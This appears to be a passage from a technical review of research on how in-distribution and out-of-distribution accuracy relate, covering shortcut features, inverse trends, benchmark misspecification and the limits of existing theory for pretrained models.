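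Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such patterns because of how they chose their models. When they plotted only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes, with all ten copies on one graph, the decline disappeared and the points formed a vertical line. Selecting models by ID accuracy has a similar effect because it discards any model that trades some ID accuracy for better OOD accuracy. Liu and colleagues kept the settings with the best ID score at each sample size, so their experiments on language models could also have missed such a trade-off.

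The inverse pattern appeared to varying degrees in four of five other datasets. It was clear in Waterbirds, where a photograph's background usually matches the type of bird, and in a dataset of research papers from different years. Among earlier language studies, Teney and colleagues found an inverse relation in three tests of textual entailment and a positive one in question answering by the same researchers. They attribute the difference to milder shifts in question answering. They also cite work showing that BERT models with different random seeds scored similarly on MultiNLI but varied widely on HANS. The stability that Awadalla and colleagues saw across six runs of RoBERTa Large may therefore not extend to tests of whether models rely on shortcuts.

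Their theory uses regression and doesn't require a shortcut's correlation with the outcome to reverse. The reliable features predict the outcome y equally well on ID and OOD data. A shortcut feature equals y plus noise, and only the amount of noise changes between the two. They prove that, if the noise changes enough, adding a shortcut to the model lowers its ID error and raises its OOD error. For example, suppose y has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The best weight on the shortcut is 0.8, and the mean squared error is 0.20. If the standard deviation of the noise rises to 2, the same weight gives an error of 2.60, compared with 1.00 for a model that ignores the shortcut and always predicts 0.

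Wrong labels can also produce an inverse relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove a lower bound on OOD error for linear classifiers when the training data are noisy and contain nuisance features, which carry no information about the label. A plausible explanation is that a model uses these features to memorise mislabelled examples, which barely lowers its accuracy until the features are distributed differently in new data.

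It is unclear how common inverse relations are. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only one dataset in depth, and Miller and colleagues had already found no linear trend on that dataset. Few people would build the models that the diversity penalty produces. But the ordinary classifiers also showed the inverse relation, which is enough to reject a general rule that better ID accuracy brings better OOD accuracy.

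### Whether benchmarks with a line test for shortcuts

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular benchmarks don't contain the harmful shifts they are supposed to test. Under such shifts, models that exploit shortcuts should gain ID accuracy but lose OOD accuracy. On these benchmarks, the two rise together instead, and ordinary training often gives the best OOD accuracy.

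They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on shortcuts, and report that the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo's *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition. The shortcut's correlation with the label must reverse out of distribution, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise. The table of shortcut strengths above includes both cases, the reversal at −1 and the weak signal below about 0.41.

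They audited leading OOD datasets and found that most still show the line. For better tests, they recommend looking for real-world events, such as a pandemic, that changed a correlation.

However, a strong linear trend across a whole test set can hide parts of it where the trend reverses. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for groups of OOD examples on which models with higher ID accuracy did worse. Some of these groups contained more than half of the OOD test set. A search through enough subsets would find some reversals by chance, but the groups were also semantically coherent, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

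The two-feature example shows how an average can hide such a group. Suppose the shortcut stays at full strength in 90 percent of the OOD examples and reverses in the other 10 percent. The classifier that uses both features scores 87.9 percent overall, compared with 84.1 percent for the reliable feature alone, but it scores only 50 percent on the reversed examples. An average over 15 question-answering datasets could hide a reversal much as it hid the unusual results on SearchQA.

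*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 2024 study by Nastl and Hardt, in which models that used every available feature did better in new settings than models restricted to features thought to cause the outcome. Machlanski and colleagues looked at the datasets with the largest differences and found that many of the other features kept a stable relation to the outcome, while several of the supposedly causal ones did not. In their own simulation, the model with all the features did better than the causal model when the non-causal relations stayed the same, but worse when those relations reversed.

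They agree that a small shift may not penalise a shortcut, but they don't conclude that models should avoid every non-causal feature. Symptoms don't cause an illness, but a model that diagnoses illnesses should still use them. Whether a benchmark where models fall on a line is misspecified therefore depends on its purpose. SquadShifts helps predict how well a model will answer questions about reviews, but not how well it would answer if the questions no longer shared words with the passage.

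Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, shows why a model's training behaviour can't tell us whether the line will hold either. In that analysis, a classifier that has learned to rely on a shortcut loses some accuracy if the shortcut is less reliable in the test data, and does worse than guessing if the shortcut's correlation with the label reverses.

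### What the theory doesn't explain about large pretrained models

The Gaussian theorem allows a pretrained model to lie above the line but doesn't predict when it will. In experiments by Miller and colleagues, networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned stayed on the ordinary line for CIFAR-10 and satellite images, but not for wildlife photographs. Miller and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that ImageNet teaches networks to ignore camera angle, which would help with new camera traps but not with satellite images, which are all taken from above. The strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also seemed to affect the relation on wildlife photographs, which the theory doesn't explain.

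When Miller and colleagues used ImageNet networks to label CIFAR-10 pictures zero-shot, without any CIFAR-10 training, the networks followed a separate line closer to equal ID and OOD accuracy. This makes sense because they had no training that favoured the original test set over the new one. Two CLIP models lay between this line and the ordinary one. The same reasoning fits the prompted question-answering models above the SQuAD trend, but not Liu and colleagues' zero-shot entailment and sentiment models, which did not lie above the trend.

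The theory also cannot predict the slope for a new pair of text datasets. Nobody knows how to measure μ, σ or Δ for Wikipedia passages and Reddit posts, so researchers can only fit the line after testing the models. The theorem covers only accuracy on two-class problems, not F1 scores. It does not explain why fine-tuned models from four pretraining families share a line on SquadShifts, or why the line bends on DROP.

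The effect of scale is another gap. Teney and colleagues argue that more training data of the same kind won't remove an inverse relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, because the bias stays in the same proportion. The published version of *Accuracy on the wrong line* reports that larger datasets don't fix the problem it studies and may make it worse. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen criticises the assumption that training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

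These arguments are weaker for a model that can learn from rare exceptions to a shortcut, because a larger dataset contains more such exceptions. Tu and colleagues found that pretrained models can learn this way. None of the theories here predicts how many exceptions a pretrained model needs, or whether exceptions seen in pretraining still help after fine-tuning on data that contain almost none.
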